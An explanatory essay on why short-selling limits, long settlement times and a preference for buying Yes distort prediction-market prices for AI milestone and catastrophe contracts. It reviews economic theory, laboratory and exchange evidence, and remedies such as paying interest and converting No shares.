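Someone who owns none of a company's shares but thinks they are overpriced can bet against them by selling short, which usually means borrowing a share, selling it and buying it back later. Regulators, brokers and lenders can make this expensive or impossible. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977), the economist Edward Miller argued that prices are too high when this happens, because optimists can act on their opinion by buying, while pessimists who own no shares can only stay out of the market.

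Suppose 100 traders can buy shares that pay $1 each if an AI disaster happens by some date. Their estimates of the probability are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, averaging 10%. There are only ten shares, each trader may own at most one, and nobody may sell short. The ten most worried traders buy the shares at 18 cents each. At a price of p cents, 100 × (20 − p)/20 traders want a share, and this equals ten only when p is 18.

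The fifty least worried traders could now become certain that the disaster is impossible. The mean belief would fall from 10% to 7.5%, but the price would stay at 18 cents because none of them was going to buy at that price anyway. ("Pessimists" here are people who expect the share to pay nothing. In a disaster market, they are the people who are optimistic about AI.)

If each trader may also sell one share short, the price falls to 9 cents. At that price, 55 traders want to own a share, and they can buy the ten original shares plus 45 from short sellers.

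Miller also predicted that prices rise with disagreement. If beliefs in the example ran only from 5% to 15%, the mean would still be 10%, but the price under a ban would be 14 cents instead of 18.

His argument depends on shares being scarce. With eighty shares in the example, the price under a ban would be only 4 cents, well below the mean belief, because even fairly unworried traders would have to own one. Allowing short sales would lower it further, to 2 cents. A ban therefore raises the price however many shares there are, but raises it above the mean belief only when there are fewer than fifty.

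### Rational buyers and missing sellers

When short selling is banned, some of the people who are not trading may have information that would lower the price. Miller's buyers overlook this, though they could easily work it out, whereas a careful buyer would reduce her estimate to allow for it. Diamond and Verrecchia (1987), in *Constraints on Short-Selling and Asset Price Adjustment to Private Information*, compare Miller's market to a referendum in which people can vote yes or abstain. The result is biased if a motion needs only more yes votes than no votes, but requiring some fixed number of yes votes could remove the bias. They argue that rational traders make a similar correction, so a ban does not make prices too high on average.

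In their model, an asset is worth either $1 or nothing, with equal chances. At most one trader arrives in each period. Some traders know the true value, and the others buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker, who trades with anyone, sets prices at which she expects to break even. She cannot tell who is informed, so she estimates the asset's value from what traders do.

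Their numerical example sets every probability to one half: that someone wants to trade in a given period, that this trader is informed, and that she already owns a share. When short selling is allowed, a purchase moves the price from 50 cents to 75, a sale moves it to 25, and a period without trade leaves it at 50.

A ban on short selling halves the chance of a sale, from 1/4 to 1/8, and raises the chance of no trade from 1/2 to 5/8. The remaining sellers are as well informed as before, so a sale still moves the price to 25 cents. But a period with no trade now lowers the price to 45 cents, because someone may have wanted to sell short and been unable to. The average price after one period is 0.25 × 75 + 0.125 × 25 + 0.625 × 45 = 50 cents, so the ban introduces no bias.

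However, the ban makes the price adjust more slowly. If the asset is worthless, the average price after one period is 43.75 cents without a ban and 45 cents with one. Diamond and Verrecchia prove that a ban delays the adjustment to both good and bad news, but more so to bad news. In the numerical example, their formulas imply that evidence (measured by the logarithm of the odds) builds up about 25% more slowly when the asset is worthless and 16% more slowly when it is worth $1.

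A restriction milder than a ban can have the opposite effect and make prices adjust faster. If short sellers had to wait for the proceeds of their sales, people who sell because they need cash would drop out, while informed traders would carry on. A sale would then move the price to about 17 cents instead of 25. Diamond and Verrecchia think this overall effect is unlikely in practice. They also assume an interest rate of zero, so that waiting costs an informed trader nothing, but that assumption is far from true for a contract that settles in ten years.

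Their correction may not work well for AI contracts, for two reasons. First, traders can infer little from a quiet period when the market has few traders. If the chance that someone wants to trade in a given period were one in ten instead of one in two, a quiet period under a ban would lower the price only to 49.3 cents. Second, the correction assumes that people disagree because they have different information, but much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe is between people who have read the same papers and draw different conclusions. A worried trader who already knows that many people disagree with her has little reason to change her mind when they don't trade, so Miller's account may fit her better.

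### Buying in order to resell

Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that when traders cannot sell short but can buy in order to resell, a price can exceed what even the most optimistic trader thinks the asset will pay.

Suppose everyone gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Next year an AI company will publish test results, which everyone thinks are equally likely to be strong or weak. One group of traders would raise its estimate to 35% after strong results and lower it to 5% after weak ones. The other group expects strong results to provoke strict regulation, so it would lower its estimate to 10% after strong results and raise it to 30% after weak ones.

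If each group has enough money to buy all the shares, the price will be 35 cents after strong results and 30 cents after weak ones. A share is therefore worth 32.5 cents today to anyone who plans to sell next year, although nobody thinks the milestone has more than a 20% chance. If people could sell short freely, and the two groups had equal influence on the price, the price would be 20 cents today, then 22.5 cents after strong results or 17.5 cents after weak ones.

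Miller, like Harrison and Kreps, predicts the level of the price, while Diamond and Verrecchia predict how quickly it adjusts. If Miller is right, a price of 18 cents on an AI disaster is too high on an ordinary day, and a reader should adjust it downward. If Diamond and Verrecchia are right, 18 cents is a fair estimate most of the time, but it will fall slowly when someone privately learns that the danger is smaller than people thought.

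### Laboratory tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter knows what the asset is worth and decides who may sell short. Fellner and Theissen (2011), in *Short Sale Constraints, Divergence of Opinion and Asset Value*, ran 18 sessions with 140 economics students in Bonn, 40 of whom took part twice. Ten students at a time traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 100 or 200 units. In some sessions they received private signals of varying precision about its value, and in others they received none. Each group traded for ten rounds with short selling and ten without.

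Banning short selling raised the price by about 5 units, or 3.3% of the asset's expected value of 150. The effect was about as large among experienced traders, so inexperience doesn't seem to explain it. Miller had predicted that the effect would grow with disagreement, but it did not. Fellner and Theissen suggest that this was because they had told the students truthfully how reliable the signals were, whereas traders outside the laboratory are often overconfident about what they know. The published version, *Short sale constraints, divergence of opinion and asset prices* (Fellner-Röhling and Theissen, 2014), reached the same two conclusions.

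An effect of 3.3% is larger than it sounds, because the asset always paid at least 100 units. Only a coin flip for another 100 was uncertain, and that part is like a $1 contract on an event with a 50% chance. In the sessions without private signals, students paid 127.95 units on average when they could sell short and 133.33 when they could not, which puts the coin flip at about 28 and 33 cents on the dollar, respectively. The ban on short selling therefore raised the contract's price by more than 5 cents, bringing it closer to the correct 50 cents.

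Veiga and Vorsatz (2008), in *The Effect of Short-Selling on the Aggregation of Information*, found the same pattern with a different design. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Maastricht traded an asset worth 125, 375 or 525 units. In each round, three students in each group privately learned one value that the asset did not have, and three others learned the other, so together the six could work out the true value. In half of the sessions, each student could sell up to ten shares short.

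When the asset was worth 125, the average last price was 346 without short selling and 283 with it, so short selling reduced the error from 221 units to 158. When the asset was worth 525, the average last price was 423 without short selling and 389 with it, so short selling increased the error from 102 units to 136. When the asset was worth 375, prices were close to the true value with or without short selling.

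These results suggest that short selling mainly lowers prices, rather than helping them reflect information faster. If it mainly helped information reach the price, the price should have moved closer to the asset's value both when that value was 525 and when it was 125. Instead, the price fell in both cases. With practice, though, short selling did bring the price much closer to the asset's value when that value was low. By the third time the value was 125, Veiga and Vorsatz's fitted price was 235 with short selling and 338 without.

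Haruvy and Noussair (2006), in *The Effect of Short Selling on Bubbles and Crashes*, also found that looser limits on short selling lowered prices without making them follow the asset's true value. They used a type of experiment known for producing price bubbles, in which all traders had the same information about an asset that lasted for many rounds. According to Fellner and Theissen, prices with short selling could fall significantly below the true value. Haruvy and Noussair tested a cap on the number of shares a trader could sell short and a requirement to hold cash in reserve, which had similar effects. The cash requirement more closely resembles the collateral that prediction markets require.

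Not every experiment finds an effect. *The effect of short selling and borrowing on market prices* compared markets that allowed short selling, borrowing money, both or neither, and found no significant difference in prices. Markets with the same rules varied a great deal, and traders based their forecasts on past prices whatever the rules.

Evidence from stock markets is harder to interpret because nobody knows what a stock is really worth. Fellner and Theissen's review found that most studies supported Miller, with some notable exceptions. In one field experiment, a large asset manager withheld randomly chosen stocks from the lending market. This made them harder to sell short, but their prices did not change significantly.

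*Are Short-selling Restrictions Effective?* (2023) used an American rule that restricts aggressive short selling once a stock has fallen 10% during the day. It compared stocks just above and just below this threshold in the same hour of trading. Restricted stocks had 8% less short selling, and their daily returns were 0.35 percentage points higher. This fits Miller's prediction, but a simple version of his theory also implies that the increase would reverse after the restriction ended. It did not, perhaps because short sellers had already pushed some of these stocks too low.

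The evidence that short selling lowers prices is fairly good, but the evidence that it makes them more accurate is mixed. None of these experiments used an event with a probability of a few percent, the range in which the catastrophe contracts usually trade.

### Buying No instead of selling short

A two-sided prediction market doesn't have the fixed supply of shares that Miller assumes, because a doubter who buys No can create a new Yes share. The doubter doesn't have to borrow anything to do this. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (Groeger, 2016) reports that PredictIt works this way.

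If each of the 100 traders in Miller's example can buy one Yes share or one No share, fifty choose each side and the price is 10 cents, equal to the mean belief. But the price still doesn't reflect how confident the doubters are. If the lower half came to think the disaster impossible, they would still hold one No share each and the price would stay at 10 cents. Their new confidence would affect the price only if they bet more.

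Full collateral makes No shares expensive when the price is low. At a price of 10 cents, a No share costs 90 cents, nine times as much as a Yes share. Suppose each trader has $10 and stakes all of it on the side that looks better, as in Manski's model. At 10 cents, the fifty worried traders could buy 5,000 Yes shares, but the fifty doubters could afford only about 556 No shares. The price would have to rise to 16.7 cents before demand for Yes and No shares matched. This is almost as high as the 18 cents in Miller's example, where nobody could sell short.

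Traders who put everything on a small disagreement are an extreme case. With equal wealth and the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume, the price would again be 10 cents. The price of a real contract depends on how much money each side has and how much risk it will take. It also depends on how long the money will be locked up, since a 10-cent gain on 90 cents is much less attractive if it takes years.

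Some markets have made it less convenient to bet against an outcome. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, traders could buy a bundle of one share in every possible outcome for $1, then sell the share they did not want. In a contest with five candidates, someone who doubted a candidate trading at 20 cents could buy a bundle and sell that candidate's share. Her net cost would be 80 cents, and she would receive $1 if any of the other four won, just as if she had bought No at 80 cents. But she would need $1 up front and have to make an extra trade.

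Fees can also take a larger share of profit from No buyers. Suppose a platform keeps 5% of withdrawals. Someone who buys No at 90 cents, wins and withdraws the dollar pays 5 cents, which is half of her profit. Someone who buys Yes at 10 cents and wins also pays 5 cents, but out of a profit of 90 cents. A flat fee per share affects the two sides more equally. If both traders expect to make 2 cents a share, a 1-cent fee takes half of each trader's expected profit.

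### Reluctance to bet against things

Even when people can bet against an outcome, they seem to do it too little. Google ran internal markets in which employees used play money to forecast things such as product launches. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, by Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, found that traders were reluctant to sell outcomes short, which left prices too high. The paper calls this short aversion. Google used bundles like Iowa's, so it's hard to tell how much of the reluctance was psychological and how much was due to the extra step of getting a bundle first.

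Becker (2026) found a preference for Yes in Kalshi trades, and inconvenience cannot explain it because Kalshi offers No directly. People who accepted standing offers bought a disproportionate amount of Yes at low prices, and Yes shares did worse on average than No shares bought at the same price.

Groeger's data suggest something similar, though less directly. He studied PredictIt's contracts on the 2016 Iowa Republican caucus, in which 4,452 people traded shares in 14 candidates. The average prices of Yes shares in Donald Trump, Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio were 62, 45 and 7 cents. These add up to $1.14, although at most one of the three could win. The averages may cover slightly different days, so the sum is approximate, but the Yes prices in the Anthropic valuation contract also added up to more than $1. At PredictIt's average prices, buying No on all three candidates would have cost $1.86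 and paid at least $2, before fees.

Even when traders can buy No, they may not do so when the evidence changes. Groeger found that few traders moved away from the candidates they started with. Many were still betting against Cruz, the eventual winner, in the last ten days.

A preference for buying Yes can make an AI event look more or less likely, depending on how the exchange words the question. Exchanges usually ask whether something will happen, such as whether a company will announce AGI before 2030, so this preference would make both milestones and disasters look more likely than traders think they are. If an exchange instead asked whether 2030 would arrive without such an announcement, the same preference would make AGI look less likely. An exchange could test for this by listing both versions of the question. If the two Yes prices added up to well over $1 for long, traders would be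 paying extra for contracts labeled Yes.

### Shares in unlisted AI companies

The market for shares in an unlisted AI company resembles Miller's example much more closely than Kalshi or Polymarket does. The number of shares is limited, the company can usually restrict who buys them, and outsiders have almost nowhere to borrow them. An investor who thinks the company is worth half its reported valuation can decline to invest, but this does not lower the price that more optimistic investors pay.

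A pessimist who cannot sell Anthropic short could short the listed companies that own part of it, but this is a poor substitute. According to Astral Codex Ten, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each owned about 10% of Anthropic in March 2026. If Anthropic were valued at $500 billion, a 10% stake would be worth $50 billion. If that valuation then halved, an owner worth $2 trillion would lose $25 billion, or 1.25% of its value. Ordinary news about the owner's other businesses could easily move its share price by more than that.

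Ventuals, an online trading platform, has offered outsiders a more direct bet. Astral Codex Ten describes its contract on Anthropic as a perpetual future that attempts to track the company's valuation and resolves when the company goes public. (Its price fell and then recovered within days of the Pentagon's action against Anthropic in late February 2026.)

A future is a contract whose value rises and falls with the price of an underlying asset. The buyer, who is long, gains when the price rises, and the seller, who is short, gains when it falls. Both put up collateral, and neither needs to own the asset. An ordinary future expires on a fixed date, when its price has to match the asset's. A perpetual future never expires, so it needs another mechanism to keep its price close to the asset's.

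The usual device is a funding payment, which traders make to each other at regular intervals. The platform calculates a reference price for the asset. If the future trades above the reference, longs pay shorts, and if it trades below, shorts pay longs. When a bitcoin future is too expensive, traders can also buy bitcoin and short the future, collecting the payments at little risk. They generally can't do this with an unlisted company, so keeping the future's price close to the value of the shares depends mostly on the funding payments and the eventual stock-market debut.

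Suppose a perpetual future is worth $1 for every $1 billion of an AI company's valuation, the reference price is $550, and the daily funding payment is 2% of the difference between the future's price and the reference. If the future trades at $600, each long pays each short $1 a day. After fifty days, the short has collected the full $50 difference, even if the price has not moved.

For a trader who expects the company to go public at a valuation of V after T days, and who ignores interest and risk, the break-even price is:

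price = (V + kT × R) / (1 + kT)

Here R is the reference and k is the daily funding rate. If she expects a debut at $600 billion in fifty days, kT is 1 and her break-even price is $575, halfway between her forecast and the reference. If she expects the same debut in a hundred days, her break-even price falls to about $567. The longer people expect to wait, the closer the price stays to the reference and the less it reflects what they think the company is worth.

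This also makes it expensive for pessimists to sell short. Someone who expects a debut at $400 billion in fifty days only breaks even if she shorts at $475. If the price stays there, she pays $1.50 a day, or $75 in total, which equals her gain from being right. Traders can sell short in this market, but they pay for every day the price is below the reference.

The accuracy of the future's price therefore depends heavily on where the platform gets its reference price. If it uses the latest funding round or private share sales, the reference price comes from transactions in which pessimists could not sell short. The funding payments then pull the future's price back towards a reference price that may already be too high, for the reason Miller gave.

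The platform could instead base the reference partly on the future's own recent prices. If outside valuations had a weight of one third and recent prices two thirds, a steady difference of $50 from the outside valuation would count as about $17. Funding payments would be a third as large, and the trader who expected $600 billion in fifty days would break even at $587.50 instead of $575. The price would better reflect what traders expect, but the outside valuations would do less to keep it from drifting if traders were wrong.

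Short sellers also risk being forced out by a temporary price rise. A trader who shorts at $600 with $120 of collateral would lose all of it if the price reached $720, and the platform would normally close her position before then. She would not recover her loss even if the company later went public at $400 billion. Fellner and Theissen describe experiments by Bhojraj and colleagues in which looser collateral requirements sometimes made overpricing worse, even though they made short selling easier. Someone who buys No on an ordinary prediction market must put up more money at the start, but a temporary price rise cannot force her to sell.

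## Why do contracts that settle years ahead misstate beliefs?

A trader who buys No at 90 cents and wins gains about 11%, which is an excellent return if the contract settles next week. If it settles in ten years, she gains only about 1% a year and would do better with a savings account, even if she is certain to win. Traders in her position tend not to trade, so the price can stay far from what nearly all of them believe.

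### The prices at which a trader does nothing

Suppose a trader thinks a contract has a probability q of paying Yes. She can earn a return of r a year elsewhere, and the contract settles in T years. She cares only about expected winnings, plans to hold until settlement and earns no interest from the exchange. At a price of p, she buys Yes only if

p ≤ q / (1 + r)^T

and she buys No, which costs 1 − p, only if

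1 − p ≤ (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

Between these two limits, she does better by keeping her money elsewhere.

A sceptic might put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 5% when a contract on it has four years to run. If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in four years is worth 85.5 cents to her today, so a Yes share is worth 4.3 cents to her and a No share 81.2 cents. She buys Yes at 4.3 cents or less, and buys No only if the Yes price is at least 18.8 cents. If Yes trades at 15 cents, the market's apparent estimate is three times hers, but she has no financial reason to correct it.

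The gap between the limits is 14.5 cents whatever she believes, because a dollar loses that much value over the wait. Nearly all of the gap is above her estimate if she thinks the event unlikely (here 13.8 cents above and 0.7 below), and nearly all of it is below if she thinks the event likely.

The range widens quickly with the wait and with the return available elsewhere. For a trader who believes 5%, it looks like this:

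| Years to settlement | Earning 4% a year elsewhere | Earning 10% a year elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 4.5 to 13.6 cents |
| 4 | 4.3 to 18.8 cents | 3.4 to 35.1 cents |
| 10 | 3.4 to 35.8 cents | 1.9 to 63.4 cents |

American shares have returned roughly ten percent a year over the long run. Part of that return compensates investors for risk, so the right-hand column overstates the effect for cautious people.

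The same formulas give the range of beliefs at which a trader stays out of the market. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents and had about 3.7 years to run. Leaving aside the interest that Kalshi pays, a trader who could earn 4% a year elsewhere had no reason to trade if she put the chance of a payout between 35% and 51%. At 10% a year, the range was 20% to 63%, which probably includes the estimates of a large share of the people who have thought about the question.

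### Selling before settlement

Selling early may make the sceptic's trade worthwhile. If she expects the Yes price to fall from 15 cents to 10 within a year, she can buy No at 85 cents and sell it at 90, earning 5.9% instead of her 4%. But the traders who would have to push the price down face the same calculation. If she is right about AGI but wrong about the other traders, she has to wait the full four years.

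An exchange could try to shorten the wait with a chain of one-year contracts. When each contract expired, it would pay the current price of the next one, and only the last would depend on whether AGI had arrived. But if every contract in the chain is 10 cents too expensive, a trader who buys No on the first gains nothing, because it settles at a price that is also 10 cents too high. She profits only if the error shrinks while she holds her position, so she may still have to wait for the last contract to settle.

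### Unequal stakes push prices towards 50 cents

Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, argued that lock-up affects the two sides of a contract unequally because they put different amounts of money at risk. If lock-up kept equal numbers of buyers away from each side, the price might not move much.

Suppose a Yes share that pays $1 in four years trades at 20 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 25% chance of happening values the share at 25 cents, so she expects to gain 25%, or 5.7% a year. A trader who thinks the chance is 15% disagrees with the market by just as much, but she has to pay 80 cents for a No share that she values at 85. She expects to gain 6.25%, or 1.5% a year. If both can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the first buys and the second stays out. When the Yes share trades at 80 cents instead, the No buyer trades and the Yes buyer stays out. Low prices therefore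 end up too high, and high prices too low.

Maresca sets out Antweiler's formula for how much each person trades. It assumes exponential utility. Let d be the fraction of a dollar's value that is lost by waiting (0.145 for four years at 4%). A trader who buys Yes wants a number of shares proportional to

ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p − d))

and one who buys No wants a number proportional to

ln((p − d) / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q))

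If either expression is negative, she doesn't buy that side. The second is always negative when p is below d, so nobody buys No when Yes costs less than 14.5 cents, not even someone who is certain that the event won't happen.

The effect on the price can be large. Suppose eighty traders think an AI disaster has a 5% chance and twenty think it has a 50% chance, and all have the same appetite for risk. If the contract settles tomorrow, the formulas give a price of 8.7 cents. If it settles in four years and money earns 4% elsewhere, they give about 20 cents, even though the traders' beliefs are the same.

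### Evidence from Intrade

*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds a waiting cost to Manski's model and reaches a similar conclusion. Traders whose beliefs are close to the price drop out, and for most plausible distributions of belief the price then moves towards 50 cents. This is the same pattern as the favourite-longshot bias, but ordinary impatience can produce it even when traders make no mistakes about probabilities.

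They tested the prediction on Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. Their data covered 1,787 markets and 512,612 transactions, mostly on sports and politics. A few famous contests accounted for much of the trading, so the researchers drew only ten transactions from each group of related markets. They also treated each group as a unit when calculating the margin of error, because results within a group are linked. For example, only one candidate can win an election.

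Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. Political markets were further off, at 10.9% and 92.8%. Page and Clemen found that the bias was stronger in transactions with more than 100 days to go, in both political and non-political markets, though the margins of error were wide in the smaller groups.

Page and Clemen tested whether traders could have profited from these errors by applying a simple rule to the later half of their markets: buy anything priced above 50 cents and sell anything below. The rule returned 9.55% on average, before discounting for the time to settlement. A trader who discounted the future at 25% a year would have gained nothing. That rate is high, but perhaps not for a keen gambler, who would have to forgo a year of other bets to make this one.

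The link with time may exist only because people usually know less about more distant events and so forecast them less well. Page and Clemen accept that their data can't rule this out.

Their model also fails at extreme prices. If savings accounts pay 5%, nobody should trade a one-year contract above about 95 cents or below 5, because one side would earn more from savings even if it won the bet. Intrade's users did trade at those prices, and Page and Clemen suggest that some of them enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the displayed price. Such traders may especially affect the price of a contract on AI catastrophe, because tying up money for years drives away those who would otherwise bet against them.

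The longest of these markets ran for 649 days, less than half the time that remained on Kalshi's 2030 contract in April 2026. AI contracts are probably biased in the same direction, but estimating the size of that bias requires extrapolation.

### A 4% chance of the Second Coming

Polymarket listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. Gebele and Matthes (2026) report in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* that No traded at around 96 cents for months. Taken as a probability, that price would mean traders saw about a 4% chance of the Second Coming that year.

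A more ordinary explanation is that the bet ties up money. Someone who spent $1,000 on No at 96 cents would earn about 4.2%, but only after leaving the money on Polymarket for most of the year. A safe bank deposit pays close to that, without the risk that a crypto exchange fails or an arbiter makes a strange decision. Traders could therefore have been certain of the outcome and still have refused to pay 97 cents.

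This explains why nobody pushed the Yes price to zero, but not why anyone bought Yes at 4 cents. Some buyers may have bought it as a joke or out of religious belief. Others may have hoped to resell, since traders who hold No and need their money back before the year ends have to sell it for less, which raises the price of Yes. In either case, a few such purchases can keep the price of an unlikely event from falling if betting against them earns no more than a bank deposit.

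A price is also easy to manipulate when traders have little reason to correct it. Suppose an exchange opens a second contract, which pays $1 if the price of Yes in the first contract rises from 3 cents to more than 5 by the end of the month. A trader buys 20,000 Yes shares in the second contract at 10 cents each, for $2,000. She then spends $4,000 on 100,000 Yes shares in the first contract, at an average of 4 cents, which pushes the price above 5 cents. She collects $20,000 from the second contract and makes $14,000 overall, even if her shares in the first become worthless. The traders who took the other side of her $4,000 purchase had to put up $96,000 and may wait most of a year to gain about 4%. If they had been less willing to trade on those terms, she could have moved the price for less money.

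### How large is the discount on Polymarket?

Gebele and Matthes describe prices with a short formula:

P = E[X] × D

Here E[X] is the expected payout, which for a $1 contract is the probability of winning. D is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, and it falls as the wait gets longer. The settlement discount includes the return available elsewhere, the inconvenience of tying up money, and any doubt about whether the platform will pay.

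If everyone is certain of the outcome, E[X] is 1 and the price equals D. Gebele and Matthes therefore looked for Polymarket contracts in which one side had cost at least 90 cents for seven days in a row, without a large reversal afterwards. For each waiting time, they took the highest prices, reasoning that these reflected the least doubt about the outcome. They then calculated the annual return a buyer would earn at those prices.

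The highest prices imply an average return of 3.06% a year under the strictest definition of "highest", and 4.36% and 6.89% under two looser definitions that include slightly lower prices. People could plausibly want any of these returns for leaving money on a crypto exchange.

Gebele and Matthes next compared 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more with what the contracts paid. The gap by which prices fell short of payouts grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days until settlement. Correcting the prices for the discount shrank this effect by 48%, 60% or 88%, depending on which of the three returns they used. After the largest correction, the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

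Returns this high could substantially distort the prices of AI contracts. Suppose everyone thought a disaster impossible, but a few people still bought Yes on a contract with four years to run. If doubters demanded a return of 3.06% a year to buy No, the Yes price could stay at 11 cents. If they demanded 6.89%, it could stay at 23 cents. These figures assume that the exchange pays no interest, and they extrapolate well beyond the data, which mostly cover waits of up to about a year.

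### Doubt can look like a discount

Suppose a No share costs 92 cents a year before it settles. That price fits traders who are certain of winning and want a return of 8.7%, but it also fits traders who want only 4% and see a 4.3% chance of losing. Gebele and Matthes call the difficulty of telling these cases apart the main threat to their method, because doubt about the outcome tends to grow with the time remaining, just as the discount does.

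They try to limit the problem by choosing contracts whose outcomes are nearly certain. The ones they checked by hand included contracts on whether the Earth is flat, whether US inflation would reach 8.1% in 2025, when it was running far below that, and whether the US government would default by 2027. Insurance against such a default cost about 0.15% a year, so fear of default could explain only a small part of the discount. Any remaining doubt about the outcome makes the implied return too high.

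The method's exclusion of contracts whose prices later reversed is harder to defend, because it removes many of the cases in which doubters were right. If 100 contracts trade at 95 cents and five of them fail, the prices are perfectly calibrated. Without the five failures, the other 95 look underpriced, even though traders did not discount them for the wait. If reversals are more common in longer contracts, this exclusion alone could make the apparent underpricing grow with the time to settlement.

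It is also a problem that the 88% comes from the highest of the three assumed returns. A larger correction removes more of the slope, and a large enough one would remove all of it. Gebele and Matthes also estimated the discount on some events and applied it to others, where the horizon effect shrank by 56% to 93%. That shows the pattern is common across Polymarket, but doubt about distant events could be just as common. Their lower figure of about half seems safer.

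The discount has some independent support. Before the November 2024 election, the implied returns on longer contracts tended to rise and fall with the interest rate on Aave, a crypto lending service where many Polymarket users could have put their money instead. The correlation was only about 0.3 for 90-day contracts, and it weakened around the election as traders less interested in crypto arrived.

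Dividing a price by D recovers the belief behind it only when one side is nearly certain. For Kalshi's 44-cent contract, D is 0.865 at 4% a year over 3.7 years. Dividing the Yes price by D gives a 51% chance of an announcement. Dividing the 56-cent No price by D gives a 65% chance of no announcement, or a 35% chance of one. Traders whose beliefs fall between 35% and 51% stay out, and readers can't tell from the price alone which end of that range is closer to the truth.

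### Paying interest on positions

The obvious remedy is to pay traders for waiting. Maresca reports that Kalshi began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. In February 2026, Kalshi's rate was 3.25% and Polymarket's was 4%. Kalshi pays on cash and open positions, whereas Polymarket pays only on positions in certain long-running contracts.

Paying 3.25% interest on the 44-cent contract brings in people who would otherwise earn a similar rate in a savings account. If a trader can earn 4% elsewhere, the range of beliefs at which she stays out shrinks from 35–51% to about 42–45%, assuming the price doesn't change. If she can earn 10% elsewhere, the range shrinks only from 20–63% to about 27–57%.

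Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its long contracts were still biased. Page and Clemen point out that most accounts may have been too small to qualify, and that the best traders had better uses for their money. A trader who makes 2% on each of five successive trades in a year earns more than 10%, so a contract that ties up her money for that year has to offer at least as much. The traders whose judgement would most improve the price therefore need the highest returns to take part.

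Traders also earn interest on the current value of a position, which may be less than they paid. If someone buys 1,000 shares at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents, she earns interest on $250 rather than the $500 she paid. Even if she turns out to be right, she earns less interest while other traders disagree with her.

Near-certain contracts trade closer to a dollar on Kalshi than on Polymarket, and their prices depend less on the time remaining. Gebele and Matthes say one would expect this if interest compensated traders for having their money tied up until settlement. They don't claim that interest caused the difference, because the two exchanges also have different users, fees and contracts.

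They also describe how Polymarket's selective payments could backfire. A trader who holds equal numbers of Yes and No shares in a contract that earns the payments can collect 4% without bearing any risk from the event. She will then want a return of more than 4% before she buys a near-certain share in a contract without payments, so the discount on that share could grow. They had not clearly seen this happen.

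### Investing the collateral

Antweiler proposed a more ambitious remedy, in which the exchange would invest traders' cash in a diversified portfolio suited to each person's attitude to risk. Warren Buffett's wager on Long Bets, a site for long-term bets in aid of charity, is a small precedent. According to *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Buffett did not let the site hold the $640,000 stake, which went into a US Treasury bond instead. The bond was worth $1 million by 2012, and the money then went into shares of his company, Berkshire Hathaway.

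Investing traders' stakes in stocks would compensate people who could earn 10% elsewhere, but it could distort the prices of AI contracts in a new way. Suppose each contract pays one unit of a stock-market fund instead of one dollar, and traders expect a unit to be worth $2 if AGI arrives and $1 if it doesn't. Even if they all agree that the chance of AGI is 30%, a Yes contract should cost 0.30 × 2 / (0.30 × 2 + 0.70 × 1), or 46% of a unit. Treasury bonds would reduce this problem, but they would also pay less.

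### Converting No shares

Polymarket has another remedy for contracts with several possible outcomes, exactly one of which must come true. It lets traders convert No shares in some outcomes into cash and Yes shares in the others.

Suppose an exchange lists three answers to the question of when a company will announce AGI: "before 2028", "2028 to 2030" and "later or never". A doubter buys one No share in each of the first two. If either of those answers proves correct, only one of her shares pays, and she receives $1. If the third is correct, both pay, and she receives $2. Because she will receive at least $1 in every case, the exchange can give her that dollar at once and replace her two No shares with one Yes share in "later or never" without changing her total payout.

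Conversion reduces the discount because she receives most of the money immediately. Suppose she is certain that the third answer is correct, all three contracts settle in four years and money earns 4% elsewhere. Without conversion, each No share is worth 85.5 cents to her. With conversion, the pair is worth $1 now plus a Yes share worth 85.5 cents, so each No share is worth 92.7 cents and the discount falls from 14.5 cents to 7.3. When a trader holds one No share in every outcome except the one she expects, conversion divides the discount by the number of No shares. With eight outcomes, the discount would be about 2 cents.

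Polymarket's prices fit this account. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain No shares usually cost more in contracts that allowed conversion than in those that did not. They also cost more in contracts with six to eight outcomes than in those with three to five. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with Kalshi, because both kinds of contract trade on the same exchange and the theory predicts which kind will have the higher prices.

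An exchange could apply the conversion rule to AI timelines by listing separate periods, as in the example. Kalshi's AGI contracts instead have overlapping deadlines, so an announcement in 2027 would make both "before 2028" and "before 2030" pay. The rule in its current form doesn't apply to such a set. It also doesn't help with a single contract on whether an AI disaster will happen, because a doubter can hold only one kind of No share.

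### Maresca's simulated traders

Few long contracts have run from start to finish since the exchanges began to pay interest, so its effect on them is hard to measure. Maresca used simulated traders instead. Each market had ten copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 each. Maresca told half the copies to accept high risk and the other half to accept medium risk.

The agents did not know the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. Each saw the results of 200 random draws made with that probability, so an agent who saw 12 successes would estimate about 6%. They then traded Yes and No shares for ten rounds. Afterwards, they could put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a risky one.

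Maresca told some groups that the event would settle in four days and others that it would settle in two years. Over two years, the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one was expected to return 20%. Some groups also earned interest on their shares, at the same rate as the safe asset. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
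|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the last price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |

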